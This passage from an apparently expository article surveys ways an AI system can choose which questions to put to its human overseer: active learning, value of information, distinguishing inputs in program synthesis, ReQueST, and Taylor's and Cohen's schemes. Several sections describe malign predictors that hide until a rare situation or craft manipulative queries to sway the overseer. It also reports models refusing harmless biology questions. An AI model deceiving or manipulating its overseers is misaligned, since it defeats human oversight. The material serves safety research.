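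Dasgupta's proof measures a question by the average weight of the hypotheses its answer removes, without rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. If hypotheses with total weight 0.9 say yes and hypotheses with total weight 0.1 say no, the question removes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 on average. Suppose the answer to another question first removes "yes" hypotheses with total weight 0.8, leaving 0.1 on each side. The original question now removes only 0.1. The proof relies on the fact that a question's value by this measure never increases as other questions are answered. Information gain can increase, and in this example it rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

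Golovin and Krause call a property of this kind adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns for plans that adapt to each answer. Their own limit for generalised binary search is weaker, at Q* × (ln(1/w_min) + 1)², but they think their argument is easier to extend to other problems.

These guarantees assume that the human's answers are definite and correct, and that the list of hypotheses is finite and includes the right one. Nowak also analyses a version for unreliable answers, which updates the weights gradually instead of eliminating hypotheses. The dependence on w_min is a further problem for a predictor like Solomonoff induction, which has infinitely many hypotheses with ever smaller weights, so the limit grows without end. For a finite list of K hypotheses, Golovin and Krause describe a fix from earlier work that raises the smallest weights to a minimum before choosing questions.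 The resulting factor grows only with log K.

Very unequal weights can mislead the greedy method. Dasgupta constructs cases in which the heaviest hypothesis has a weight of 1/2 and the lightest has 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The best plan needs fewer than 3 questions on average, while the greedy method needs at least n/2, or at least 10 when n = 20. The greedy method goes wrong because it ignores how one question affects the usefulness of the next. A question that removes little weight may leave a group of hypotheses that is very easy to split.

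In other cases, no plan for choosing questions helps much. Suppose one rule labels all of the day's 100,000 questions "no", and each of 100,000 other rules labels a different question "yes" and the rest "no". Each "no" from the human then eliminates only one rule. If the first rule is right, proving it takes all 100,000 answers. Dasgupta shows that this happens even with very simple rules, such as straight lines that separate points on a circle, because a line can cut off any one point from the others.

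Nowak gives conditions under which good questions do exist. Suppose every hypothesis predicts yes for one question and no for another, and the designers can get from the first to the second through a series of intermediate questions. If only one hypothesis's prediction changes at each step, then at some step half of them have changed, and the question at that step splits the list in two. If at most k predictions change at any step, Nowak proves that the greedy method needs at most a fixed multiple of log K questions, where the multiple depends on k and on how evenly each hypothesis's predictions divide between yes and no. In the best case, 1,024 hypotheses take at most 18 questions, while any method needs at least 10.

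### Differences that nobody cares about

Designers may not need to know exactly which rule is right. Suppose that, of the 100,001 rules above, the rule that always predicts "no" gets half of the weight and the rest share the other half equally. The predictor then gives "no" a probability of 1 − 1/200,000 on every question. If the always-no rule is right, the predictor's total excess loss over the day is about 0.72 bits, within the 1 bit that Christiano allows. The first day is therefore already good, although identifying the rule could take 100,000 judgements.

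Expected information gain rewards settling any difference between hypotheses, even one that doesn't affect what the system should do. Lindley intended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach decisions. When a system acts on its predictions, choosing situations by this measure can waste most of the human's time.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system that learns what to value from descriptions of outcomes, with high ratings for happy people and low ratings for pointless suffering. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things that say they are happy are valuable, which would lead the system to build cheap animatronic figures. A cautious system would ask about features that the examples leave open. But it might spend the first week asking about wind patterns and the second asking about differences in elevation, and not ask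 whether the figures need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest.

Suppose 40 features are still open, including the presence of brains, and each independently has a 50% chance of mattering. A question about any one feature then gains 1 bit, so all the questions score the same. If the system picks among them at random, it will ask about brains at around the twentieth question on average.

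Houlsby and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They divide the system's unknowns into those of interest and **nuisance** unknowns, and count only the information gained about those of interest. To do this, the designers group hypotheses that agree on the unknown of interest, and treat each group as a single hypothesis that makes the group's average prediction. If the only unknown of interest is whether brains are necessary, the question about brains still yields 1 bit, but the question about wind yields nothing because both groups make the same prediction about it.

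Someone still has to say which differences are of interest, and Soares wanted a system that could work this out itself. He suggested studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, or finding some other compact criterion. He pointed out that a system with a good model of humans may already have the data to deduce that they care more about brains than about breezes. The difficulty would be getting it to use that knowledge correctly.

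*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes a related criticism of BALD, which can select questions about a model's internal settings even when those settings hardly affect the predictions anyone wants. To avoid this, the designers must specify which inputs the model will have to make predictions about. They could do so in Christiano's problem because the questions come from the same distribution every day. But if they weight each input by how often it occurs, the rare departures of a malign hypothesis will have almost no effect on the score.

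### Weighing the cost of a mistake

The designers can instead score a question by how much its answer would reduce the expected cost of the system's next decision. Decision theorists call this the value of information. Let C(a, h) be the cost of taking action a when hypothesis h is right. Then

value(x) = min_a Σ_h w_h C(a, h) − Σ_y P(y) min_a Σ_h w_{h|y} C(a, h),

where P(y) is the predictor's probability for answer y and w_{h|y} is the weight of h after that answer. The first term is the expected cost of the best action without asking. The second is the expected cost of the best action after hearing the answer.

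Suppose an email assistant has time to ask its user one question. It can ask whether she signs her messages "Regards" or "Best wishes", which it considers equally likely. A wrong guess would cause her embarrassment worth about $1. Or it can ask whether it may delete her old messages. It is 99% sure she would be glad to have them gone, but there is a 1% chance she needs them for a court case, in which case deleting them would cost her $10,000. Keeping them needlessly would cost her $10 in storage. She will answer either question correctly.

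| | Sign-off | Old messages |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Expected cost of the best action without asking | $0.50 | $9.90 |
| Expected cost after her answer | $0 | $0 |
| Value of the question | $0.50 | $9.90 |

The sign-off question yields about 12 times as much information, but the question about old messages saves about 20 times as much in expected cost. The question about old messages is worth only $9.90, although the possible loss is $10,000, because the assistant can safely keep the messages. It would do so without an answer, at an expected cost of 0.99 × $10, since deleting them has an expected cost of $100. If storage were free, the question would be worth nothing, because the assistant should then keep everything.

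A score that weights mistakes by how serious they are is better for a system that acts, but harder to use. The methods of this kind that Houlsby and colleagues reviewed needed an update for every candidate question and answer, and required advance information about which cases the system would face. In their experiments, the best of these methods needed a median of 1.4 more labels than BALD to reach the same accuracy, despite using more information and taking much longer to run. Another did worse, partly because its formula counted errors on examples already labelled, which can lead a method to pick only safe questions. Those experiments measured ordinary accuracy, so they offer little guidance for cases where one mistake is ten thousand times as serious as another.

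Looking one answer ahead is also riskier when questions are scored by how much they would reduce expected harm. The assistant should delete the messages only if the chance of a court case is below about 0.1%. Suppose it can ask only indirect questions, and no single answer would bring the chance below 0.5%. It would keep the messages whatever she said, so each question has a value of zero. A purely greedy assistant would therefore never ask any of them, even though several answers together might have settled the matter. Each question would still have some expected information gain, so designers could use that measure to choose among questions about the same high-stakes decision.

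It is safer for the designers to set the costs themselves than to let the predictor supply them. If the predictor supplies them, a malign hypothesis with most of the weight can predict that its departures from the intended hypothesis will do no harm, and the questions that would expose it will score close to zero. The designers can also set a minimum weight for the intended hypothesis when they calculate the score. With a minimum of 1/1024 and a possible loss of $1,000,000, acting on the wrong rule has an expected cost of nearly $1,000, enough to rank the question above those about fonts and sign-offs.

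## Finding or constructing the situation to ask about

Before a score can rank questions, there has to be a list of them. For the system that predicts whether its overseer would approve an email, the shortest useful list is the emails it has to decide on today. A longer list adds emails it will probably have to send later, such as a reply to a customer who threatens to sue. The longest list contains every email anyone could write, and a computer can search it for the email on which the hypotheses disagree most.

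Questions that have already arrived are real, and comparing the hypotheses on them takes only computer time. If two hypotheses give different answers to one of the day's questions, the computer finds that question at once. But if such a question arrives only once in ten years, the system discovers the disagreement only when it needs an answer, and the overseer may be asleep. Forecast and constructed questions let the designers ask before an answer is needed. Constructed questions can also cover situations that have never occurred, but a computer that builds a question to cause disagreement may build one that nobody can sensibly answer.

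### Inputs that separate two programs

Construction works best in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues used it in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (2010) to work out what malicious software does. Malware writers often obfuscate their code, rewriting it so that people can't easily follow it. Investigators have no description of what the code is meant to do, but they can run it on any input and record the output. *Sciduction* (2012), a later account of the method, treats the obfuscated program as an oracle, or source of answers, which is the human's role in Christiano's problem.

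The investigators first choose some components, such as "subtract 1". The hypotheses are all the programs that can result from connecting these components. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Run the malware on an input or two and record the outputs.
2. Find a program P that reproduces every recorded output.
3. Look for a second program Q that also reproduces them, together with an input on which P and Q give different outputs. This is a **distinguishing input**.
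4. Run the malware on that input, add the result to the record and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when no such Q exists.

An SMT solver does the searching. This software takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or shows that there are none. In step 3, the unknown values are the input and the connections inside Q.

For example, suppose the malware changes the last 1 in a number's binary form to 0, so that 6 (110 in binary) becomes 4 (100). The investigators know only that the input 4 gives 0. Their components include AND, which compares two numbers and keeps a 1 only where both have one.

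| Round | Two programs that fit the record | Distinguishing input | Their outputs | Malware's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "always 0" and "x AND (x − 1)" | 6 | 0 and 4 | 4 |
| 2 | "(x − 1) AND 4" and "x AND (x − 1)" | 7 | 4 and 6 | 6 |

Each answer eliminates one of the two programs. If the solver can't find another program that fits all three results and differs from "x AND (x − 1)" on at least one input, the procedure ends.

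This ending gives a much stronger guarantee than an ensemble can, because the solver's "none exists" covers every possible input, while ten networks that agree on a million test questions may still disagree on the next one. A 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and a program that differs from the right one on a single value would almost certainly survive any feasible amount of random testing. The solver can still find that value because it works from the structure of the programs instead of trying inputs one by one. According to *Sciduction*, the number of runs depends on what the malware does, not on how heavily it is disguised.

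The solver's work can be slow. *Syntia*, a later project on obfuscated code, describes finding distinguishing inputs as the most computationally intensive part of the method. The guarantee also depends on realizability, meaning that the right program can be built from the available components. If it can't, the procedure may finish with a wrong program. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, therefore include a separate correctness check once a single program remains. They also assume that the oracle always answers correctly, which is reasonable for a program but less so for a person.

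The basic procedure accepts any distinguishing input, even one that eliminates only a single program out of thousands. That is acceptable when an answer takes a fraction of a second to compute. When a tool writes a program from a user's examples, each answer takes the user's time, so Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, looked for the most informative input. They proved that finding it is hard in general, so their learner samples the programs that fit and uses them to estimate each input's expected information gain. On a real set of text-editing tasks, it needed only a few rounds.

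Users also find some inputs difficult to label. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own. Its method asks her a multiple-choice question instead of having her edit more photographs. It sorts the candidate programs into at most four groups of similar size and bases the question on how the groups differ, so any answer removes a similar share of the candidates. It also scores questions for how easy they are to understand.

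### Asking about imagined behaviour

Solvers cannot yet reliably give exact answers for large neural networks, so designers who use these networks have to search approximately. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". ReQueST learns what a user wants from an agent, such as a robot or a self-driving car, by asking the user to judge hypothetical behaviour.

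They illustrate the idea with the trolley problem. One user would divert a train whenever this saved lives overall, while another would never divert it towards anyone. The two agree when the other track is empty or has more people than the current one. They disagree only when the other track has some people, but fewer than the current one. That situation is rare, so ordinary data would contain few examples of it, but a computer can construct one.

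ReQueST works as follows:

1. An agent takes random actions in a training environment. A generative model learns from the record which situations are likely and what follows from each action.
2. An ensemble of four networks learns from the user's labels to classify each step of behaviour as good, unsafe or neutral. Each class has a fixed reward.
3. An optimiser invents sequences of behaviour, one for each of four objectives.
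4. The user labels every step in these sequences and the networks train on the new labels. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the user is satisfied with the networks' predictions.
5. A new agent plans its actions to earn as much predicted reward as possible.

The four objectives find different kinds of mistake:

- **Uncertainty.** The optimiser looks for behaviour on which the four networks disagree. It measures how far each network's probabilities are from the average of all four. With equal weights, this is the same quantity as the expected information gain from a label.
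- **High predicted reward.** Some of the behaviour that the networks rate most highly may be bad. The user can correct the rating before an agent exploits it.
- **Low predicted reward.** This supplies examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary data may lack.
- **Novelty.** The optimiser looks for behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled, which helps early on, when the ensemble's disagreement is not yet a reliable guide.

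Left to itself, the optimiser might produce nonsense. For each objective J, it therefore looks for the sequence τ with the largest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the probability that the generative model gives the sequence and λ sets how much realism counts. In an experiment with handwritten digits, λ was 0.1 for the uncertainty objective. With natural logarithms, an image a thousand times less likely than another loses about 0.69 on this scale, while the disagreement between four networks can add at most 1.39. A very unlikely image can therefore still win if the networks disagree about it strongly enough.

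Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In one task, an agent moves around a square and must reach a goal near the lower left corner without entering a trap in the upper right. It starts in the lower left during training and in the upper right during the test. With the comparison methods, the simulated user judged only behaviour that occurred in training. These methods recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST generated positions inside the trap for the user to judge. Its networks then recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

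The objective that maximises predicted reward was also useful here. In the networks' first training examples, states became good as the agent moved up and to the right into the goal, so the networks predicted that states further in that direction would be even better. ReQueST queried the simulated user about the upper right corner, the user labelled it neutral, and the networks stopped predicting high reward there.

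However, the experiment's setup favoured constructed questions, because ordinary behaviour in training almost never reached the trap. In the digits and navigation tasks, when the test situations matched the training ones, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, and sometimes worse. Constructing a question is worth the effort mainly when it covers something that ordinary experience misses. Even in the digits task, where the labelled examples were 5 to 9 and the test was on 0 to 4, the generative model could construct the test digits because it had trained on all ten.

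A car-racing video game shows why realism matters. The optimiser at first produced videos that people couldn't understand, even with a high λ, so Reddy and colleagues had to begin each video with a real frame and keep later frames close to what the generative model predicted. The most restricted version worked best. In the navigation task, however, the best setting was λ = 0, with no penalty for unlikely behaviour, because strict realism would have kept the questions away from the trap. The right value of λ therefore depends on how different future situations will be from past ones, which the designers may not know in advance.

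### Disagreement between finished models

A language model can write large numbers of situations in ordinary words. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and its collaborators, used such situations to look for faults in model specifications. These are documents that describe how a company wants its chatbots to behave.

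The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. For example, an internet company might ask whether to charge poor rural customers less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. The language models also wrote versions of each request in which the user already leans towards one value, because a neutral question is too easy to answer with a compromise.

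Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered over 300,000 of these requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the spread of the ratings measured how much the models disagreed. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests. On over 70,000, the models diverged strongly, with some favouring a value that others opposed.

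Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. They counted a scenario as a failure only if all five answers broke the specification, or may have broken it, according to a majority of three language-model judges. This happened in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Within the second group, the failure rate rose from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest. They summarise the increase as 5 to 13 times.

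If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. Some of these scenarios expose a contradiction. The specification tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm, so a model asked for risky information that has a legitimate research use will break one rule or the other whatever it does. Only the people who wrote the specification can settle such a case, so it is a good one to ask them about.

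But the twelve models' makers trained them on different data and wanted different things from them, so the models are not twelve hypotheses that fit the same data. A difference between a Claude model and an OpenAI model may mean only that the two companies have different intentions. The five OpenAI models are closer to a real committee because they share a specification. Even models from one company can differ for irrelevant reasons. Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, mainly because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to Opus. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in a specification are probably only one of several causes of the differences they found.

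Agreement between models doesn't prove they are correct either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the study counts as a breach of the rule that no topic is off limits. Whether or not that rule is right, a search for disagreement would not have selected this request. The judges were also unreliable, since any two of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. If one judge's objection is enough to count as a failure, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%.

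The study also has two limits as a source of questions. The language models that wrote the scenarios refused many requests on dangerous subjects, so real biological and chemical risks are underrepresented. No human answered any of the questions. At one judgement a day, answering all 70,000 would take about 190 years, so a generator on this scale still needs a score for selecting which questions to ask.

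### When the disagreement is a trap

In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Jessica Taylor objects that looking for disagreement may itself be dangerous, because a malign predictor might disagree on purpose so that a harmful question reaches the human.

Suppose the email system gives some weight to Christiano's simulation hypothesis, which here differs from the intended hypothesis on only one email, whose text is designed to manipulate its reader. A search through all possible emails for the one where the two hypotheses disagree most would find this email and show it to the overseer, who would probably never have seen it otherwise. The simulation hypothesis may lose nearly all its weight when she answers, but by then she has read the email. If the text persuades her to answer as the simulation hypothesis predicted, and the intended hypothesis did not predict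 this, the simulation hypothesis gains weight.

The question might also be meaningless. Suppose the overseer would toss a coin to answer a question made of random letters. The intended hypothesis gives "yes" a probability of 50%, the malign one gives it 99%, and each starts with a weight of 0.5. The expected information gain is 0.28 bits, more than the 0.21 bits for the dull product description. But there is an even chance that she says yes, which would raise the malign hypothesis's weight to 0.66.

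Strange questions can arise without malice. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes them as a known problem of active learning and mentions a partial solution, which is to ask only questions drawn from a realistic generative model. This should remove pages of random letters, but it is less useful against manipulation, because a skilful fraudulent email is realistic. A strong optimiser may also find texts to which the generative model wrongly gives a high probability.

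Taylor's objection becomes more serious as the search becomes more thorough. An SMT solver covers every possible input and uses the full text of every program, so it will find the one trap among 10¹⁹ harmless inputs. This matters when a person has to read the question, but not with malware, because an isolated computer can run the code on any number without harm.

### Searching weakly on purpose

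Taylor's remedy is to take questions in the order they arrive. If the predictors that have done well so far disagree about a question, the system asks the human. Otherwise it uses the answer they agree on. A malign predictor can then wait for a convenient question but cannot introduce one. Taylor thinks a question that comes up naturally is unlikely to harm the person who answers it, provided the rest of the system is well designed. That condition matters for an email system because strangers write some of the emails.

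The drawback is that the system may have to stop and wait for an answer at a bad time. To reduce this, Taylor suggests forecasting the questions that will come up and searching them for one on which the predictors disagree. The search must be deliberately weak. It may use the predictors' answers but not their internal workings, and it may consider only a limited number of questions. She argues that a question chosen this way has little mutual information with the predictors' internals, so they can't use it to show the human something highly optimised.

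Suppose a separate program forecasts n questions without consulting the predictors, and the search then picks one. A malign predictor can influence only which of the n questions the human sees, and that choice carries at most log₂ n bits of information. For a million questions, the limit is about 20 bits, less than three 8-bit characters. A search over all possible emails could carry thousands of bits, enough for a whole message. The limit would not hold if the predictor itself wrote the forecasts, because a malign hypothesis could then write the questions.

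Speed depends on how rare the revealing situation is. The table assumes the system answers 100,000 questions a day, as in Christiano's problem, and the forecasts have the same distribution as the real questions. The sample is large enough for a 95% chance of including at least one revealing question.

| How often a revealing question arrives | Forecast questions needed | Days of normal work to predict the answers | Most information the choice can carry |
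|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 300,000 | 3 | 18 bits |
| Once a year | 110 million | 1,100 | 27 bits |
| Once a century | 11 billion | 110,000 | 33 bits |

Forecasting adds little for situations that occur daily, since the system can find one by checking the day's questions. It is most useful for situations that occur every few months or years, if the designers have enough computing power. For a once-a-century situation, the search would take about 300 years of the system's normal work, which is longer than waiting for it to happen. An unrestricted search might find the same situation on the first day. In Christiano's example about prime numbers, a weak search would cover almost none of the possible questions.

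There is good reason to keep the list short, even though the number of bits in the last column grows slowly and stays small. A list of 11 billion realistic emails would include some very manipulative ones, and a malign predictor could disagree about the worst of them. The forecasts may also leave out a kind of situation that has never occurred, in which case making the list longer or shorter will not help.

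Waiting sometimes does little harm. If the system can put an email aside until morning, a disagreement that nobody foresaw causes only a delay, because the human still answers before the system acts. A self-driving car can't pause in the middle of a junction, so designers of such systems have more reason to accept the risks of constructed questions, especially if a situation could be disastrous the first time it occurs.

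Restricting the form of the question can reduce those risks. In the ReQueST navigation task, a question is a position in a square. Two coordinates of 10 bits each carry 20 bits, too few for the optimiser to construct a harmful message however long it searches. By contrast, an image from the racing game has 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or about 98,000 bits at 8 bits per colour. An email assistant could use a template such as "May I delete messages from ___ that are more than ___ old?", with ten choices for each blank. Its designers can read all 100 versions before the overseer sees any, though the template will only reveal disagreements about deleting messages.

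## Deciding each time whether to act or to ask

However many situations the designers ask about in advance, the system will meet others, and each time it must either act on its prediction or ask the human first. Under the simple rule in Taylor's scheme, the system acts when the remaining hypotheses agree and asks when they don't.

The rule prevents every wrong decision if the intended hypothesis is on the list, every hypothesis gives definite answers and the human answers correctly. When all the hypotheses agree, the intended one is among them, so their answer is right. When they disagree, the human decides, and her correct answer can't eliminate the intended hypothesis, so the same argument applies to the next decision.

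Suppose instead that the system asks a human about a random 1% of its decisions and follows a malign hypothesis in the rest. Each contested decision, one on which the malign and intended hypotheses disagree, then has a 1% chance of being audited. On average, 99 contested decisions go wrong before an audit catches one, and there is a 37% chance that the first 100 all go wrong. If one of Christiano's 100,000 questions a day is contested, catching one takes an average of about 100 days and 100,000 human judgements. Asking whenever the hypotheses disagree takes one judgement, and no contested decision goes wrong.

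Random audits are still a useful supplement because they can catch mistakes that every hypothesis shares. A 1% audit would catch such a mistake at about its hundredth occurrence on average. The rule also takes more computation, because the system has to run every hypothesis on every decision.

### Knowing what it knows

KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning turns the rule into a formal standard. As Arbital describes it, the learner faces an arbitrary sequence of questions. For each one, it must either give a prediction within ε of a good one or output ⊥, meaning "I don't know". If it outputs ⊥, it then receives the answer.

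Arbital's example has 100 experts, one of them good. The learner works like Taylor's scheme, except that it counts the experts that have done well so far as agreeing if their probabilities are all within ε of each other.

If every expert gives a 50% chance that Tuesday suits the overseer, the learner can predict 50% without asking, even though it is uncertain of the answer. But a small ε can make it ask many questions. Suppose one expert gives "yes" a 95% chance on some kind of question and another gives it 5%. If the first is right, two answers will usually favour it by more than 100 to 1. If the experts instead give 60% and 50%, reaching that ratio takes about 230 answers. A learner with ε = 0.2 can ignore the difference between 60% and 50%, but one with ε = 0.05 has to keep asking until the answers settle which expert is right.

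According to Arbital, it is hard to show that KWIK learning is possible for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors. So the standard describes what designers would want from a large neural network, but not how to get it.

### Ten mistakes or a thousand questions

Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses with definite answers. If the system asks whenever any of them disagree, each answer removes at least one hypothesis, so the system needs at most 1,023 questions and makes no mistakes.

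The **halving algorithm** always acts on the majority's answer without asking first, and receives the right answer afterwards. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses were wrong too, and it drops them. Starting with 1,024 hypotheses, it makes at most ten mistakes, because ten halvings leave only one hypothesis. If the hypotheses have unequal weights, it acts on the answer with more total weight and makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, where w is the weight of the intended hypothesis. A weight of 1/1024 again gives ten, which matches Christiano's R of 10 bits.

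But the halving algorithm needs the right answer after every decision, or at least after every mistake. In Christiano's problem, that could take 100,000 judgements a day. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove a general result about methods that are given only a random share of the answers. Applied to halving, it divides the limit on mistakes by that share. With 1% of the answers, the limit rises from ten mistakes to an average of 1,000.

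The gap between the two approaches can be even wider. In the earlier case, one rule always predicts "no" and 100,000 others each make a different exception. A system that keeps predicting "no" until it sees a "yes" makes at most one mistake, because the first "yes" identifies the right rule, while a system that must never make a mistake may have to ask all 100,000 questions.

Designers can also choose a rule between these two. The system asks only if the minority makes up at least a certain share of the remaining hypotheses, and otherwise follows the majority. The table gives the worst cases for 1,024 hypotheses, assuming the system learns of every wrong decision afterwards.

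| Smallest minority that makes the system ask | Most questions | Most wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis | 1,023 | 0 |
| 1% | 293 | 1 |
| 10% | 49 | 2 |
| It never asks (halving) | 0 | 10 |

A threshold of 1% avoids more than two thirds of the questions and allows only one wrong decision. This works well if mistakes are ordinary. But if one of the hypotheses is malign, that wrong decision may be the most harmful one available, and later corrections can't undo permanent damage. Kosoy has proposed a rule that accounts for the total weight of the malign hypotheses, so that they can never decide a vote.

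### Asking when the answer is close

**Selective sampling** is a related approach for a human whose answers are partly random. The learner predicts an answer to every question and then decides whether to ask for the human's. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, SAGE.

SAGE's working model gives a probability to each possible answer. The **margin** is the gap between the probabilities of the most likely answer and the next. SAGE also keeps every other model whose predictions have been close enough to the working model's on the questions asked so far. It finds the largest difference between any of these models' predictions and the working model's on the present question, and requests a human judgement when the margin is no larger than a fixed multiple of that difference.

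For example, suppose the working model gives "approve" 80% and "reject" 20%, a margin of 60 percentage points. If the other models' figures differ from these by at most 10 points, "approve" is still the more likely answer in all of them, so SAGE doesn't ask. If some differ by 40 points, "reject" could be the more likely answer, so SAGE asks.

Sekhari and colleagues prove limits on both mistakes and questions. In the simplest case, there are K models and the true margin is always larger than ε. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of mistakes beyond those of the true model is then at most

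log K / ε,

and the number of questions is at most

E × log K / ε².

E is the **eluder dimension**. Roughly, this is the length of the longest list of questions in which, for each question, some models match on all the earlier ones but differ on that one. It is large for the rules with one exception each, where matching answers to 99,999 questions don't determine the last answer. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any method with a similar limit on mistakes needs an increase of this sort in the number of questions in the worst case. Selective sampling therefore saves many questions when the models differ in common situations, but it may not when each model differs from the others in a different rare situation.

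SAGE also has two drawbacks for a system that acts. It makes its prediction before it asks, so an answer improves later decisions but not the present one. It may also keep asking about matters on which the human is undecided. If the overseer is equally likely to accept or refuse a Tuesday meeting, the margin stays near zero however much SAGE learns about her, whereas a KWIK learner would predict 50%.

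### An imitator that asks with its leftover probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a system that imitates a human and asks the human whenever its main hypotheses leave it in doubt. It can imitate a human who chooses partly at random, and it works in environments that never reset, where one mistake could change everything that follows.

The imitator first ranks its hypotheses by weight. A hypothesis joins the **top set** if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the heavier ones. Suppose four hypotheses have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.0999 and 0.0001. With α = 0.001, only the first three are in the top set. A smaller α lets in more hypotheses and makes the imitator more cautious.

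For each possible action, the imitator then finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to the human choosing it. The imitator takes the action without asking with that probability. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the human with the remaining probability. The table applies this to the three emails from the discussion of expected information gain, with the accuracy and sales hypotheses both in the top set.

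| Email | Chance of approval under the two hypotheses | Imitator approves | Imitator rejects | Imitator asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: suggests Tuesday | 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B: admits a fault | 95% and 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| C: accurate but dull | 99% and 60% | 60% | 1% | 39% |

While the intended hypothesis is in the top set, the imitator can never take an action that the human would never take, because the minimum probability for that action is zero. This holds even if a malign hypothesis has 99.9% of the weight. The malign hypothesis can still use up the human's time by causing questions, and it can slightly shift the balance between actions the human might take. If the overseer would approve half of a certain kind of email and the malign hypothesis predicts 40%, the imitator approves 40%, rejects 50% and asks her about the remaining 10%. She approves half of those, so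 the overall approval rate is 45%.

The method therefore depends on keeping the intended hypothesis in the top set. Cohen and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that the chance it never drops out is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If α is a hundredth of w, the chance that it ever drops out is at most 1%.

Theorem 1 limits how much the imitator asks. If θ_t is the probability that it asks at step t, and there are |A| possible actions, then

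E[Σ_t θ_t³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking over all future steps, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero. But the expected number of questions can still be infinite. For example, if θ_t = 1/√t, the cubes add up to about 2.6, but the imitator asks about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stops asking.

Theorem 5 shows that if a harmful event would be extremely unlikely with the human making every decision, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the intended hypothesis stays in the top set. The theorem assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. Unlike earlier results on imitation, it doesn't assume any upper limit on how bad an event can be.

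Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agent who sends restaurant requests for three fussy clients. Each request has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client, the agent says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses about how she chooses. A client quits if some other pattern fits the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own.

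In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked 486.75 ± 52.63 questions per run and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation in about 12,300 steps per run on average, so the agent handled about 4% of the requests herself.

The theoretical limits are far weaker. There are 17 possible actions, 16 combinations of features and doing nothing. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the limit in Theorem 1 is

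17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰.

This bound again applies to the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, so the expected number of questions in T steps is at most T^(2/3) × (2 × 10⁵⁰)^(1/3). That is smaller than T only after about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps, and until then the theorem would allow the imitator to ask at every step. The guarantee in Theorem 5 is similarly weak here. Over 32,768 steps, it is informative only for events whose probability would be below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹) if the human were acting.

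Much of the gap comes from the factor α⁻³. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved. They suggest that the imitator first watch the human make a series of decisions, so that the intended hypothesis has a much larger weight by the time the imitator starts to act. This works if many of the wrong hypotheses make early mistakes.

The hypotheses about the travel agent make mistakes early because they disagree about everyday requests. None copies her perfectly until one critical evening and then deviates, as a malign hypothesis would. The experiment shows that the method can work with few questions when the uncertainty is ordinary, but it is little evidence about malign hypotheses, the case that worries Christiano.

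### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), gives a different reason to ask. It studies a system that can ask a **mentor**, a human or other supervisor who shows it what to do in the current situation. The system's payoff for a decision is the probability that the decision doesn't cause a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all T decisions without a catastrophe. The system's **regret** is the mentor's chance of doing so minus its own.

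Their first result is that no method can do well in general. If the rate of asking falls towards zero as T grows, the worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

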